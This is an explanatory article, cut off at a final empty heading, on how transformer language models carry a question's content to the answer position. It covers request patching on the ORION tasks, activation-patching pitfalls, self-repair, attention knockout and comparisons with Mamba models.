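# How Transformer Language Models Gather a Question into the Representation That Produces the Answer

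## What the model has to do between reading a question and answering it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. They answer a question piece by piece, computing the first piece from one vector (a list of numbers) at the last position of the prompt. The question must therefore affect that vector, or the model would give the same answer to every question about a text. Researchers study how this happens in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs.

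*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) introduces a collection of tasks in which a model has to find something in a text. One prompt tells a short story about a veterinarian named Christopher in the city of Valencia. The prompt then gives a question, "What is the city of the story?", and the start of a reply, "The story takes place in". The right next word is "Valencia". If the question and the start of the reply had been about the character's job, the right word would have been "veterinarian".

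Variengien and Winsor divide every such prompt into a context and a request. The context here is the story, which they reduce to a table with three entries: Valencia is the city, Christopher is the main character, and veterinarian is his job. The request works like a database query that returns the name whose role is "city". The model has to combine the two at the answer position, which is the last token of the prompt, "in".

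However, "takes place" in the opening of the reply already indicates a location, so a model might not need the question. Variengien and Winsor also wrote prompts that all end with "The answer is" and a quotation mark, an ending that doesn't indicate what kind of answer is needed. Only the larger models they tested could handle these prompts.

### From tokens to a prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a learned vector for each. At this stage the vector at "in" reflects only the word itself and perhaps its place in the sequence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives 12 to 96 layers as a common range. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126, and each of its vectors holds 16,384 numbers.

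At every position, each layer first runs an attention step, which brings in information from other positions. A feed-forward step then passes the position's vector through a small two-stage network, which uses the same weights at every position but has no access to the other positions. Each step works on a rescaled copy of the vector, to keep the numbers in a workable range, and adds its result to the original. The running sum at a position is called its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, where anything one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it.

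Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. A feed-forward layer at "in" can transform question content already there and add facts learned in training, but it cannot retrieve question content from other positions.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at "in" with a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write this as z = W_U h + b, where h is the final vector and z holds one score for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The final vector at each earlier position predicts the token after that position. For example, the one at "city" predicts the word after "city", which is already in the prompt. Only the vector at "in" predicts what follows the whole prompt. The layers therefore have to change this vector from a representation of "in" to one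 that favours "Valencia".

A token can read only itself and the tokens before it. This rule, called the causal mask, stops a model in training from looking up the word it should be learning to predict. In the Valencia prompt, the story comes before the question, so the story's tokens can't read the question, and the vectors at "Valencia" and "Christopher" are the same whichever question follows. The question's tokens can read the story, and "in" can read everything. If the question comes first, the story's tokens can read it, but the question's tokens can't read the story.

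The mask has large practical effects. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models multiple-choice reading tests in two orders. The models averaged 69.3% correct when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. Older models without a causal mask scored almost the same in both orders. When Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. The options moved together with the question in these tests, and accuracy dropped because the options couldn't attend to the passage, so the 15-point gap doesn't estimate the effect of putting a question without options first.

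### One attention head

Each attention step consists of several heads, which work side by side, each with its own learned matrices. Let n be the answer position and h_i the vector that enters the layer at position i, after rescaling. A single head then computes its output at the answer position as follows:

1. It forms a query from the answer position's own vector: q = W_Q h_n.
2. It forms a key and a value at every visible position, the answer position included: k_i = W_K h_i and v_i = W_V h_i.
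3. It scores each position by the scaled dot product of query and key: s_i = (q · k_i) / √d, where d is the length of the query.
4. It applies the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one: a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j).
5. It takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by an output matrix: W_O Σ_i a_i v_i. The layer adds the result to the residual stream at n.

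Hydari and Iqbal work through a small example with a three-token prompt, "refund order please", and vectors of two numbers. The query at "please" is (1, 0), and the keys are (0.5, 0), (1.0, 0) and (0.2, 0), so the dot products are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. Dividing these by √2 and applying the softmax gives weights of about 0.31, 0.44 and 0.25. With values of (0.1, 0.8), (0.9, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), the weighted sum is roughly (0.50, 0.44). "Please" therefore receives a blend in which "order" has the largest weight. The weights are fairly even here, but a larger gap between the scores would put nearly all the weight on one token.

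In this calculation, the query and key matrices determine which tokens the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues describe these two functions as "completely separable."

### Two jobs for a head

Because of this division, a head at the answer position can serve the question in two quite different ways.

An attention head can copy question content into the answer position. Suppose the answer position is the word "in", and a head in an early layer attends from there mostly to the word "city" in the question. The head then adds information from the value vector at "city" to the residual stream at "in", which now contains something about cities.

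A head can also use question content already in the residual stream to choose where to read. For example, a head some layers later computes its query from the residual stream at "in", which now includes what the earlier head delivered. If W_Q turns that content into a query that matches the keys of city names, the head will put its attention weight on "Valencia" in the story, and its values will carry "Valencia" over to "in". This head doesn't need to attend to the question itself, because its query already depends on the question's content.

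Elhage and colleagues use the term Q-composition for this kind of link, in which one head's output shapes a later head's query. Earlier heads can also alter a later head's keys or values. The researchers studied toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward steps. The algebra applies to any transformer head, but it shows only that the two jobs are possible. Experiments are needed to show whether large models divide the work this way.

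The two jobs also look different in attention patterns. A head that copies from the question visibly attends to the question's words, while a head that the question steers attends to the story, so its attention pattern alone would show no link to the question. The copying may also take more than one hop. For example, a head at the question mark could gather content from "city", and a head at "in" could later collect it from the question mark, which would then be a relay token.

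### Nothing forces the question into one vector

Some older systems had to compress their whole input into a summary before producing any output, but a transformer does not have to do this with a question. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, translated English into French with two recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. The first read the English sentence and the second wrote the French one. The second network received only the first network's final state, which consisted of 8,000 numbers regardless of the sentence's length.

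Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this single vector was a bottleneck. Their system kept a vector for every source word and computed a new weighted average of them for each word of the translation, an early form of attention. It scored 26.75 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for a comparable single-vector system. The single-vector system got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the best version with attention showed no decline at 50 words or more. However, Sutskever and colleagues' single-vector system had no trouble with long sentences once they fed in the English words in reverse order, which suggests that part of the difficulty lay in training rather than in the vector's capacity.

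A transformer keeps far more. In every layer, each question token has its own keys and values, and the answer position can read them directly. With the dimensions of the original 2017 transformer (eight heads, keys and values of 64 numbers each), one token leaves 1,024 numbers per layer. A ten-token question leaves about 10,000 per layer, and a longer question leaves more. While the model writes its answer it normally stores these keys and values and reuses them, so the question remains readable for the second and third words of the answer as well. (This describes standard attention. Some newer designs replace part of it with a running state of fixed size, and in those layers the old constraint returns.)

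Some narrowing remains because a head's query often has only 64 or 128 numbers, and the information that determines where the head attends has to fit into them. This limits what one head can use at one moment, but the model can still keep information that doesn't fit in the query.

A model does not necessarily make good use of everything it can read. When Ok and Lee put the passage last, the answer position could still read all of it, yet accuracy was nearly the same as with no passage. A model may also compress the question even when its architecture doesn't require it to, if training happened to favour that.

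### Three possible arrangements

One possibility is that the model forms a compact request at the answer position. By some middle layer, the residual stream at "in" would encode the equivalent of "return the city", largely independent of the question's wording and the story before it. Later heads would use this request to find "Valencia". If so, moving this vector to a prompt with a different story should make the model name the city in that story. Variengien and Winsor did this, using a procedure called request patching, and it worked in most of the models and tasks they tried.

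Alternatively, question content could stay on its own tokens until a later computation uses it. The mask limits this when the story comes first, because the story tokens' keys are then the same for every question. A head at "in" can attend to "Valencia" for one question and "veterinarian" for another only if its query changes, so some question content must already have reached "in". That content could arrive in pieces, in different layers, without the position ever holding the whole request. Or the search could happen at the question's tokens. For example, the question mark might read "Valencia" from the story, and "in" would only have to pick up the result.

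Some evidence suggests that content rests on particular tokens before it moves to later ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on short logic problems. In early layers, the tokens stating whether a fact was true mattered most. In middle layers, the last token of the logical expression mattered most, and in late layers, the last token of the query did. Most other tokens had a negligible effect. The same pattern appeared in all four models tested. The parallel is only suggestive, because the experiments involved truth values in logic problems rather than questions about a story. The results are also consistent with a compact request that forms late.

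In the remaining arrangement, the question must come before the context so that the model can use it to mark the context. When the model processes "Valencia", attention to the question can add a match flag to that token's vector, meaning roughly "this is what was asked for". The answer position would then need only a general query for flagged items and no record of the question. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found both this arrangement and one in which the query holds the condition. They gave models lists of items and asked, for instance, which one was a fruit. When the question came after the list, certain heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had queries at the end of the prompt that encoded the condition "is a fruit". When the question came before the list, those queries had much less influence, and the model relied more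 on flags stored with the items.

The arrangements can coexist in one model, and probably within one prompt. Variengien and Winsor took vectors from the answer position of prompts with the question first, where the model could have marked the story, and inserted them into prompts with the question last. The request still transferred, so the answer position evidently held a usable request even where marks might have made one unnecessary. Finding a compact request therefore doesn't rule out marks on the story, and blocking one route may leave the answer unchanged because another route supplied it.

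## Designing prompts and interventions that separate the question from the context

An ordinary prompt can't show which of these arrangements a model uses. If a model reads the story about Valencia and answers the question about the city with "Valencia", the vector at the answer position may reflect the story, the question and the answer at once. Investigators therefore need prompts in which the question and the story vary independently. They can then copy a vector from one prompt into another to see whether it carried the question or the story.

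### Prompts built from a table and a request

Variengien and Winsor's collection, ORION, contains 15 tasks in six domains: question answering, translation, factual recall, variable binding, pattern matching and computer code. Each prompt comes with its table and with its request written as a database query. For the Valencia prompt, the request is `SELECT Name FROM Context WHERE Role = City`.

Variengien and Winsor consider the most important design rule to be that any request must have an answer in any context from the same task. If only some stories gave the character's job, a question about the job might have no correct answer when moved to another story.

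The other rules make the results easy to interpret. Every answer is a single token, and two different requests never have the same answer in the same context, so researchers can tell from the next token alone which request the model carried out. Each request may match only one row of the table. All tasks use the same table-and-request format, so one experiment can run unchanged on stories and on code. The tasks must also cover a range of abilities.

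Variengien and Winsor had ChatGPT write prompt templates with gaps and lists of words to fill them, then used automatic tests to check the finished prompts against the main rules. They studied only combinations of model and task with accuracy above 70%, since patching reveals little about a task the model can't do.

The format suits questions with one short answer in the text, but not a question like "Why did Christopher become a veterinarian?", whose answer is neither a row in a table nor a single token.

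### Reading the four possible answers

Suppose prompt 1 tells a story about Alice in London and asks for the city, while prompt 2 tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character. If C1 and C2 are the two contexts and R1 and R2 are the two requests, then R1(C2) is the city in the second story, Paris. The investigator copies the vector at the answer position of prompt 1 into the answer position of prompt 2, at the same layer, and lets the model finish.

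| Output | Notation | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | R2(C2) | The patch made no difference. The vector held no usable request yet, or later layers replaced it with the one in prompt 2. |
| Paris | R1(C2) | The request moved, and the model applied it to Bob's story. |
| London | R1(C1) | The vector already held the finished answer to prompt 1. |
| Alice | R2(C1) | The vector carried information about Alice's story, but the request still came from prompt 2. |

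"Paris" is the most informative result because neither prompt would produce it alone. Prompt 1 doesn't mention Paris, and prompt 2 doesn't ask for a city. The patched request must also have overridden prompt 2's own question, which the later layers can still access.

Variengien and Winsor measured the first three outcomes but not "Alice", the outcome to expect if the answer position collected a summary of the story before it collected the question. Recording it takes no extra model runs. Any other answer, such as "Rome", suggests that the patch damaged the computation.

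Even a clear "Paris" answer shows only that the request is present in that vector by that layer. In a post about the work, Alexandre Variengien cautions that the model may assemble the request at earlier tokens and copy it to the answer position in a final step.

### Activation patching step by step

This copying procedure is called activation patching. The version needed here has five steps:

1. Choose a source prompt and a target prompt, and check that the model answers both correctly.
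2. Run the model on the source prompt and save its vector at the answer position in every layer.
3. Run it on the target prompt without any change, and record its scores for all four candidate answers.
4. Run the target prompt again, but replace the vector at the answer position in one layer with the saved one. Everything after that layer computes as usual.
5. Compare the scores with those from step 3, then repeat for every layer and for many pairs of prompts.

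Variengien and Winsor averaged over 100 randomly chosen pairs for each task. The same steps work for smaller parts of a model, such as the output of one attention head. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend starting with the whole residual stream before moving to smaller parts.

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" finds the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds the parts that process the language. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the same idea to multiple-choice questions, using one set of altered prompts that changes the letter of the correct option and another that changes its content.

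Changing both the story and the question between the two prompts in a pair makes it possible to distinguish a head that carries the request from one that carries the finished answer. If only the question changes, the answer changes with it, so the two kinds of head look the same.

### What to put in place of the original vector

Besides vectors from other prompts, researchers also use zeros, the vector's average over many prompts, or vectors from a run with random noise added to the input as replacements. These can show that a vector matters, but not that it holds a particular request, because they don't contain another request for the model to follow.

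Noise can also mislead researchers about which parts of the model matter. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with swapping a key word for a similar one. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the middle feed-forward layers was two to five times as large with noise as with word swaps.

A second experiment suggests why. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Certain attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end. On normal sentences, they put 0.58 of their attention on that name, on average. When the researchers swapped names, the heads attended in the same way to the newly correct name. When the researchers used noise, the heads put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21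 on the other. The noise had therefore disrupted the heads' normal operation as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever possible.

Setting a neuron to zero isn't neutral either. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats each replacement as a dose of the difference between two prompts. For example, if a neuron had the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, setting it to 2 would remove the signal and setting it to 1 would reverse it. Setting it to 0 would push it twice as far past the midpoint as the reversal. If the two values were 11 and 9, zero would push it ten times as far. Using the average instead is closer to neutral overall, but the dose still differs for each pair of prompts.

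### Measuring the change

Accuracy, meaning how often the patched model outputs "Paris", is the easiest measure to interpret, but it misses changes that don't alter the top answer. Probability is more sensitive, but because it can't fall below zero, it may miss parts of a model that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 before patching, so a harmful head could barely lower it. As a result, measuring probability didn't reveal a head that other measures identified as harmful.

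Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the gap between two answers' raw scores before the softmax. Researchers usually rescale it so that 0 means "no effect" and 1 means "the full expected effect":

restoration = (patched − unpatched) / (reference − unpatched)

In an invented example for prompt 2, the measure is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Bob". This difference is −4 without a patch and +6 on a reference prompt that asks for the city in Bob's story. If the patched model gives +4, the restoration is (4 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.8, so the patch produced 80% of the effect of asking the other question.

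A difference of +4 between the patched scores for "Paris" and "Bob" doesn't establish that the model would answer "Paris". If the scores were 13 for "Paris", 9 for "Bob" and 18 for "London", the difference would still be +4, but the model would answer "London". To distinguish the four outcomes, an investigator has to report all four scores.

The formula also becomes unstable when the reference and unpatched values are close together, because a tiny change then looks large. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) describes a filter for these cases, which removed 27 of 256 pairs in one task. For answers longer than one token, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) adds the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so that the result doesn't depend only on the first digits of a number.

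Variengien and Winsor rescaled accuracy differently, setting 0 to the accuracy of answering a random question about the story (one in three if there were three possible questions) and 1 to the model's normal accuracy. They chose pairs at random, so both prompts sometimes ask the same question, and then a patch that does nothing still produces the "transferred" answer. The rescaling corrects for this.

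### Shared answers and finished answers

The four-outcome reading works only if the four answers are different. ORION's rules keep different requests from having the same answer in one story, but as stated they don't prevent two stories from being set in the same city. If Alice also lived in Paris, "Paris" could mean that either the request or the finished answer had moved. Checking every pair and discarding those with any match among the four answers avoids this ambiguity.

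When the answers differ, a patch that carries the finished answer is easy to spot because the model outputs "London". This is likely in late layers, where the model has already computed an answer. Testing every layer shows whether there is an earlier range of layers where the model outputs "Paris" instead.

If Bob's story mentions just one city, the patched vector might carry only the information that the next word is a place name, and the model would still say "Paris". To rule this out, the story could say that Bob was born in Rome and lives in Paris, and separate questions could ask where he was born and where he lives. A vector that carried only the type of answer couldn't reliably select the right city.

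### Unnatural internal states

Patching can put a model into a state that no real prompt would produce, and the model may then reach the expected answer by an unusual route. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common intervention methods produce such unnatural vectors. They also built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B using three hidden units, the third of which is inactive on every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input changed the network's output to A, as intended. For one of the two B inputs, however, the change came entirely from the third unit, so the experiment appeared to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses on natural inputs.

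An unnatural vector doesn't invalidate a result if later layers ignore the unusual part. Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how much their patched vectors differ from natural ones and to test the same patch in several contexts.

Copying the whole vector at the answer position avoids part of the problem, since that vector did occur in prompt 1, but its combination with the earlier tokens of prompt 2 is still new. The best control is a natural reference prompt, here Bob's story followed by the question about the city. If patching triggers the normal mechanism, the later layers should behave as they do on the reference prompt. When Variengien and Winsor made this comparison in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the later components' direct effects and attention patterns differed by less than 12%.

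A patch from a third story that also asks for the main character is a useful control. The patched model should still output "Bob", and any loss of accuracy indicates how much damage the copying itself does.

Software can also flag suspicious vectors. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, measures how far a patched vector lies from the normal range, accounting for how much each dimension usually varies, and its default cut-off is 2. These distances typically grow with the number of dimensions, so it makes sense to compare the cut-off with distances for natural vectors that weren't used to estimate the normal range.

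### Random heads and random subspaces

Researchers often want to patch only part of a vector, such as the subspace spanned by a few directions that seem to encode the request. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace can produce the expected answer by activating a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. The subspace may have no influence on the output when the model runs without patching. Methods that search for the directions with the largest patching effect are especially prone to this error, because they may select directions whose effect comes from activating such a pathway.

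The usual control is to patch a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on eight directions that carried much of a model's improvement from reinforcement learning. Replacing eight random directions removed essentially none of the improvement (−3%). Replacing the eight directions along which the activations varied most removed 22%, making this a stricter control.

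Random directions are a weak comparison because they capture so little of the vector. Eight random directions out of 5,120 hold about 0.16% of a vector's squared length on average, while directions that a model uses may hold far more. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that its control has this limitation and that it used only one random subspace. One remedy is to scale the random part up to the same length as the part under study, as *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* did. It's best to draw many random subspaces and compare the result for the subspace under study with the whole range of random results.

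For attention heads, the equivalent control is to patch the same number of randomly chosen heads at the same positions. If this works equally well, the heads originally selected aren't special. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds a second control, patching the selected heads from a prompt with the same rule but different random tokens. If the patch works equally well with different tokens, the heads must be carrying something more general than the particular tokens.

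### Self-repair

Removing a component may have little effect even when the model normally relies on it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in Chinchilla 7B by replacing the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on another prompt. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with its total effect, which is how much that score changes when the layer's output is replaced and all later layers respond to the change.

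For most layers, the total effect of disabling the layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though later layers also lost information they would have used. When McGrath and colleagues disabled an important attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and some feed-forward layers that normally lowered the top answer's score lowered it less. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

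Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads in several model families. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, so self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of it to the final rescaling step, which amplifies whatever remains when the vector gets shorter.

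Ahmad and colleagues found components that oppose an important neuron's signal even in the undisturbed model. When the signal weakens, the opposition weakens in proportion, which looks like repair. They therefore dispute the idea that later parts of the model start compensating only after a disturbance. Of the 81 later components they tested in four models, 68 responded linearly to the signal, of which 52 opposed it and 16 reinforced it. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. Their main evidence comes from a single task, judging statements true or false, so it doesn't rule out real backups elsewhere.

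On either account, a small drop after removing one head is poor evidence that the head is unimportant. Comparing direct and total effects exposes the problem, and removing several heads together can reveal the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely distinguished the backups from other heads, with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much more each mattered after the main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94.

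Patching in both directions also helps. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Copying one head's output from a working prompt into a failing one restores the answer, so the head looks important. Copying its output from the failing prompt into the working one changes nothing, because the other head still produces the answer, so the head looks unimportant. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe the first direction as a test of whether a component is sufficient and the second as a test of whether it is necessary.

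The two directions can rank the same components very differently. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads both ways on the John-and-Mary task. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the prompts differed only by a swap of names, and 0.51 when the second prompt used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the disagreement comes from interactions between the patched component and the rest of the model, which tend to grow as the prompts become less alike.

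Separating the request from the answer requires two different stories, but this makes the prompts less alike. A sensible compromise is to use different stories to find out what information a vector carries, and closely matched prompts, patched in both directions, to rank the attention heads.

### Attention weights are not causes

Observing that a head attends from the answer position to the word "city" doesn't show that the head affects the answer. The value vector at "city" may contain little useful information, later layers may not use what the head copies, or another head may supply the same information.

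Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review evidence of a gap between what a model attends to and what its predictions depend on. Studies from 2019 showed that very different attention patterns could lead to the same predictions, and that removing heavily attended words often made little difference. Other work that year found that the heads with the highest average attention weights weren't necessarily the ones a model needed most.

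The error is apparent when a head attends strongly to the question but patching its output changes the answer no more than patching random heads does. Self-repair could produce the same result, so the test should include groups of heads and both directions of patching. Attention patterns still help researchers decide which heads to test first. To test a route rather than a head, researchers can use attention knockout, which blocks the answer position from attending to the question in chosen layers.

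## Finding the layers at which question content reaches the answer position

Only attention moves information between positions, so an investigator can block attention from the answer position to the question in certain layers and check whether the model still answers correctly. If blocking it in layers 10 to 18 makes the answer wrong but blocking it in layers 25 to 33 changes nothing, the correct answer depends on information that the answer position gets from the question in the earlier layers, not the later ones. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, called attention knockout.

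### Attention knockout step by step

1. Collect prompts that the model answers correctly, and record the probability p that it gives to the right first token.
2. Choose the source positions, such as the words of the question, and the target position that reads them, usually the answer position. Leave the first token of the prompt out of the sources. (Geva and colleagues use "source" and "target" the other way round.)
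3. Choose a window of neighbouring layers. In every head of those layers, set the target's attention scores for the sources to minus infinity.
4. Run the model, record the new probability p′ of the same token, and compute the relative change (p′ − p) / p. A fall from 0.8 to 0.5 is a change of −37.5%.
5. Move the window up by one layer and repeat until the windows have covered the whole model.

A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero after the softmax, but the head's other weights grow so that they still add up to one. In the "refund order please" example, blocking "order" raises the weight on "refund" from 0.31 to 0.55 and the weight on "please" from 0.25 to 0.45. The head then writes a different mixture to the residual stream, so some of the loss may come from material that it wouldn't normally have added.

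Blocking experiments need to treat the first token separately because many heads attend strongly to it, whatever word it is. When Geva and colleagues blocked the subject of a factual prompt, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60% if the first token was also blocked and by up to 40% if it was not. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, blocking the words outside the subject lowered that probability by about 20% with the first token included and by less than 5% without it, so most of the apparent effect did not come from the content of those words.

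### How many layers to block at once

Blocking the flow of information in one layer may have no effect because the same information can cross in an earlier or later layer. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked nine of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL at a time, and five of the 28 in GPT-J. When they blocked the words that state what the prompt asks for in a single layer of GPT-2 XL, they saw no noticeable effect, although wider windows showed that these words mattered. Kim, Kim and Han (2025) found in *Map the Flow* that information also got around blocks that covered only a few layers in models that answer questions about videos.

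However, wide windows obscure the timing. A nine-layer window can't show whether a transfer took two layers or eight. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports two successive transfers from the image to the question in image-and-text models, which merged into one as the window widened. It makes sense to try several window sizes and trust only the patterns that persist across them.

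Blocking even a wide window of layers can fail to reveal a transfer that the model can make at many layers. Suppose question content can reach the answer position in any of layers 10 to 25, and any three of those layers are enough. Blocking a nine-layer window always leaves at least seven of them open, so it causes no loss. Blocking every layer from the bottom up would cause a loss once the block reached layer 23, since only two useful layers would remain. Blocking every layer from some point to the top would cause a loss if the block started at layer 12 or earlier. The bottom-up block shows how late the transfer can start, and the top-down block shows how early it can finish.

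### Relay tokens make the direct route look unimportant

Question content may also reach the answer position indirectly, through an intermediate token. In that case, blocking only the direct route from the question tokens to the answer position understates how much the answer depends on the question.

Zhang and colleagues' results with images show how large this error can be. They studied LLaVA models, which turn an image into a row of vectors and place it before the question in the prompt. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the answer position from reading the image made almost no difference on five of six types of question, and only a slight difference on the sixth. Blocking the question's tokens from reading the image in the lowest layers reduced the right answer's probability by about 60% on average. The same block around layer 10 reduced it by about another 21% on four of the six types. The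 answers depended heavily on the image, but its content reached the answer position through the question's tokens.

The same can happen within a question. If the question mark in the Valencia prompt has picked up content from "city", blocking attention from "in" to "city" leaves that copy available. One remedy is to block attention from the answer position to the whole question and everything after it. Another is to block attention from the later tokens to the question and compare the loss with that from the direct block alone. If the question comes before the story, the story's tokens can also relay the question's content, which can be tested by comparing knockouts across the two orders.

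Broad blocks have their own drawback because they can remove more than question content. In the LLaVA models, the question tokens also hold information from the image, so blocking the answer position from attending to them removes both. Knockout therefore shows where information flows but doesn't identify that information.

Zhang and colleagues also found signs that information moves through the question in two stages, from its main part to the answer options and then to the answer position. For questions like "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", blocking the answer position from attending to the options impaired the answer most, while blocking it from the rest of the question had little effect. For questions like "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", blocking it from the correct option had little effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that options at the end of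 a question can collect information from the whole question before passing it on, while options in the middle can't attend to the words that follow them.

This explanation fits the causal mask, but the correct option is also the word the model has to produce. Blocking it could lower accuracy simply because the model can't copy "wood" from the prompt. A sharper test would let the answer position attend to the options but block the options from attending to the rest of the question. If accuracy then fell, the option positions must have been carrying information from the rest of the question as well as their own words.

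Context that comes before the question can reach the answer position without a relay. Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with detailed captions and repeated the test on Vicuna-13B, the text model inside LLaVA-1.5-13B. Information from the captions reached the answer position directly, in lower layers, while information from the question still arrived mainly in the middle layers, much as it had with the images.

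Video models resemble the image models. Kim and colleagues found that video content moved to the question's tokens in early to middle layers and from there to the answer position in middle to late layers. They then blocked all the other routes, which removed 58% of the attention connections in one 7-billion-parameter model, and its performance stayed close to the original. This shows that the remaining routes are enough, which blocking one route at a time can't show.

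### What the prompt asks for arrives before the subject

Attention knockout was first used to study factual recall, where the model has to supply the answer from its training. Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. Each prompt contains a subject and a relation. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music", "is owned by" states the relation, and the correct next word is "Apple".

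Blocking the answer position from the relation words lowered the right answer's probability most in the earlier layers, by 35% to 45%. Blocking it from the subject lowered the probability most in the middle and upper layers. The relation therefore reached the answer position before the subject did, even though the subject comes first in this example. The order was the same in prompts that state the relation first, but the relation's effect was larger and spread over more layers. Geva and colleagues attribute this difference to the first-token problem.

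Meanwhile, the vector at the subject's last token was gaining information about the subject. Geva and colleagues projected this vector onto the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-scoring words. In the upper layers, nearly half were associated with the subject, such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark" for "Iron Man". Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward steps at this token reduced the share of such words by about 88%, while switching off attention steps reduced it by less than 30%.

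At the answer position, the model then had to select one fact from many. In 68% of GPT-2 XL prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at that position ranked the final answer first. That answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention did more than copy the vector's top word. Geva and colleagues interpret the answer position at this stage as a query made from the relation that extracts the matching fact from the subject.

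The order of arrival matches this account's prediction, but it doesn't prove that the relation guides the later reading. Knockout shows that the relation words mattered early, but other tests, such as request patching by layer, are needed to establish what they contributed. The experiment also can't measure what the final token supplies by itself, because that token doesn't need attention to reach the answer position. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the word "by" is already there.

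Later work revises parts of this account. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers to factual recall at the subject's last token. Model families therefore differ in how they gather facts about the subject, so the order in which question content reaches the answer position also needs checking in each family.

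### Knockouts in Mamba models

Mamba models make a good comparison because they don't use standard attention. They carry a running state from token to token, but their equations can also be written as a table of how strongly each token affects each later one. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set chosen entries in this table to zero. They tested several Mamba models and GPT-2 on the same 672 factual prompts, which all the models completed correctly.

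The subject mattered most in the later-middle layers of every model, and Endy and colleagues found the same in Llama 3 and Mistral transformers. The relation words mattered from the earliest layers in GPT-2 but only in later layers in the Mamba models, so a model can answer factual questions without using the relation words in its earliest layers. The Mamba models also did not depend especially on the first token.

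In Mamba-1, blocking the answer position's access to itself in the last nine layers raised the right answer's probability, often to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues did not explain this increase, but it means that a change in probability after blocking may not reflect lost information. Small models looked more fragile than large ones, partly because nine layers made up 37.5% of the smallest model. Blocking fewer layers at a time made the small models behave more like the large ones.

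### Questions whose first step resolves too late

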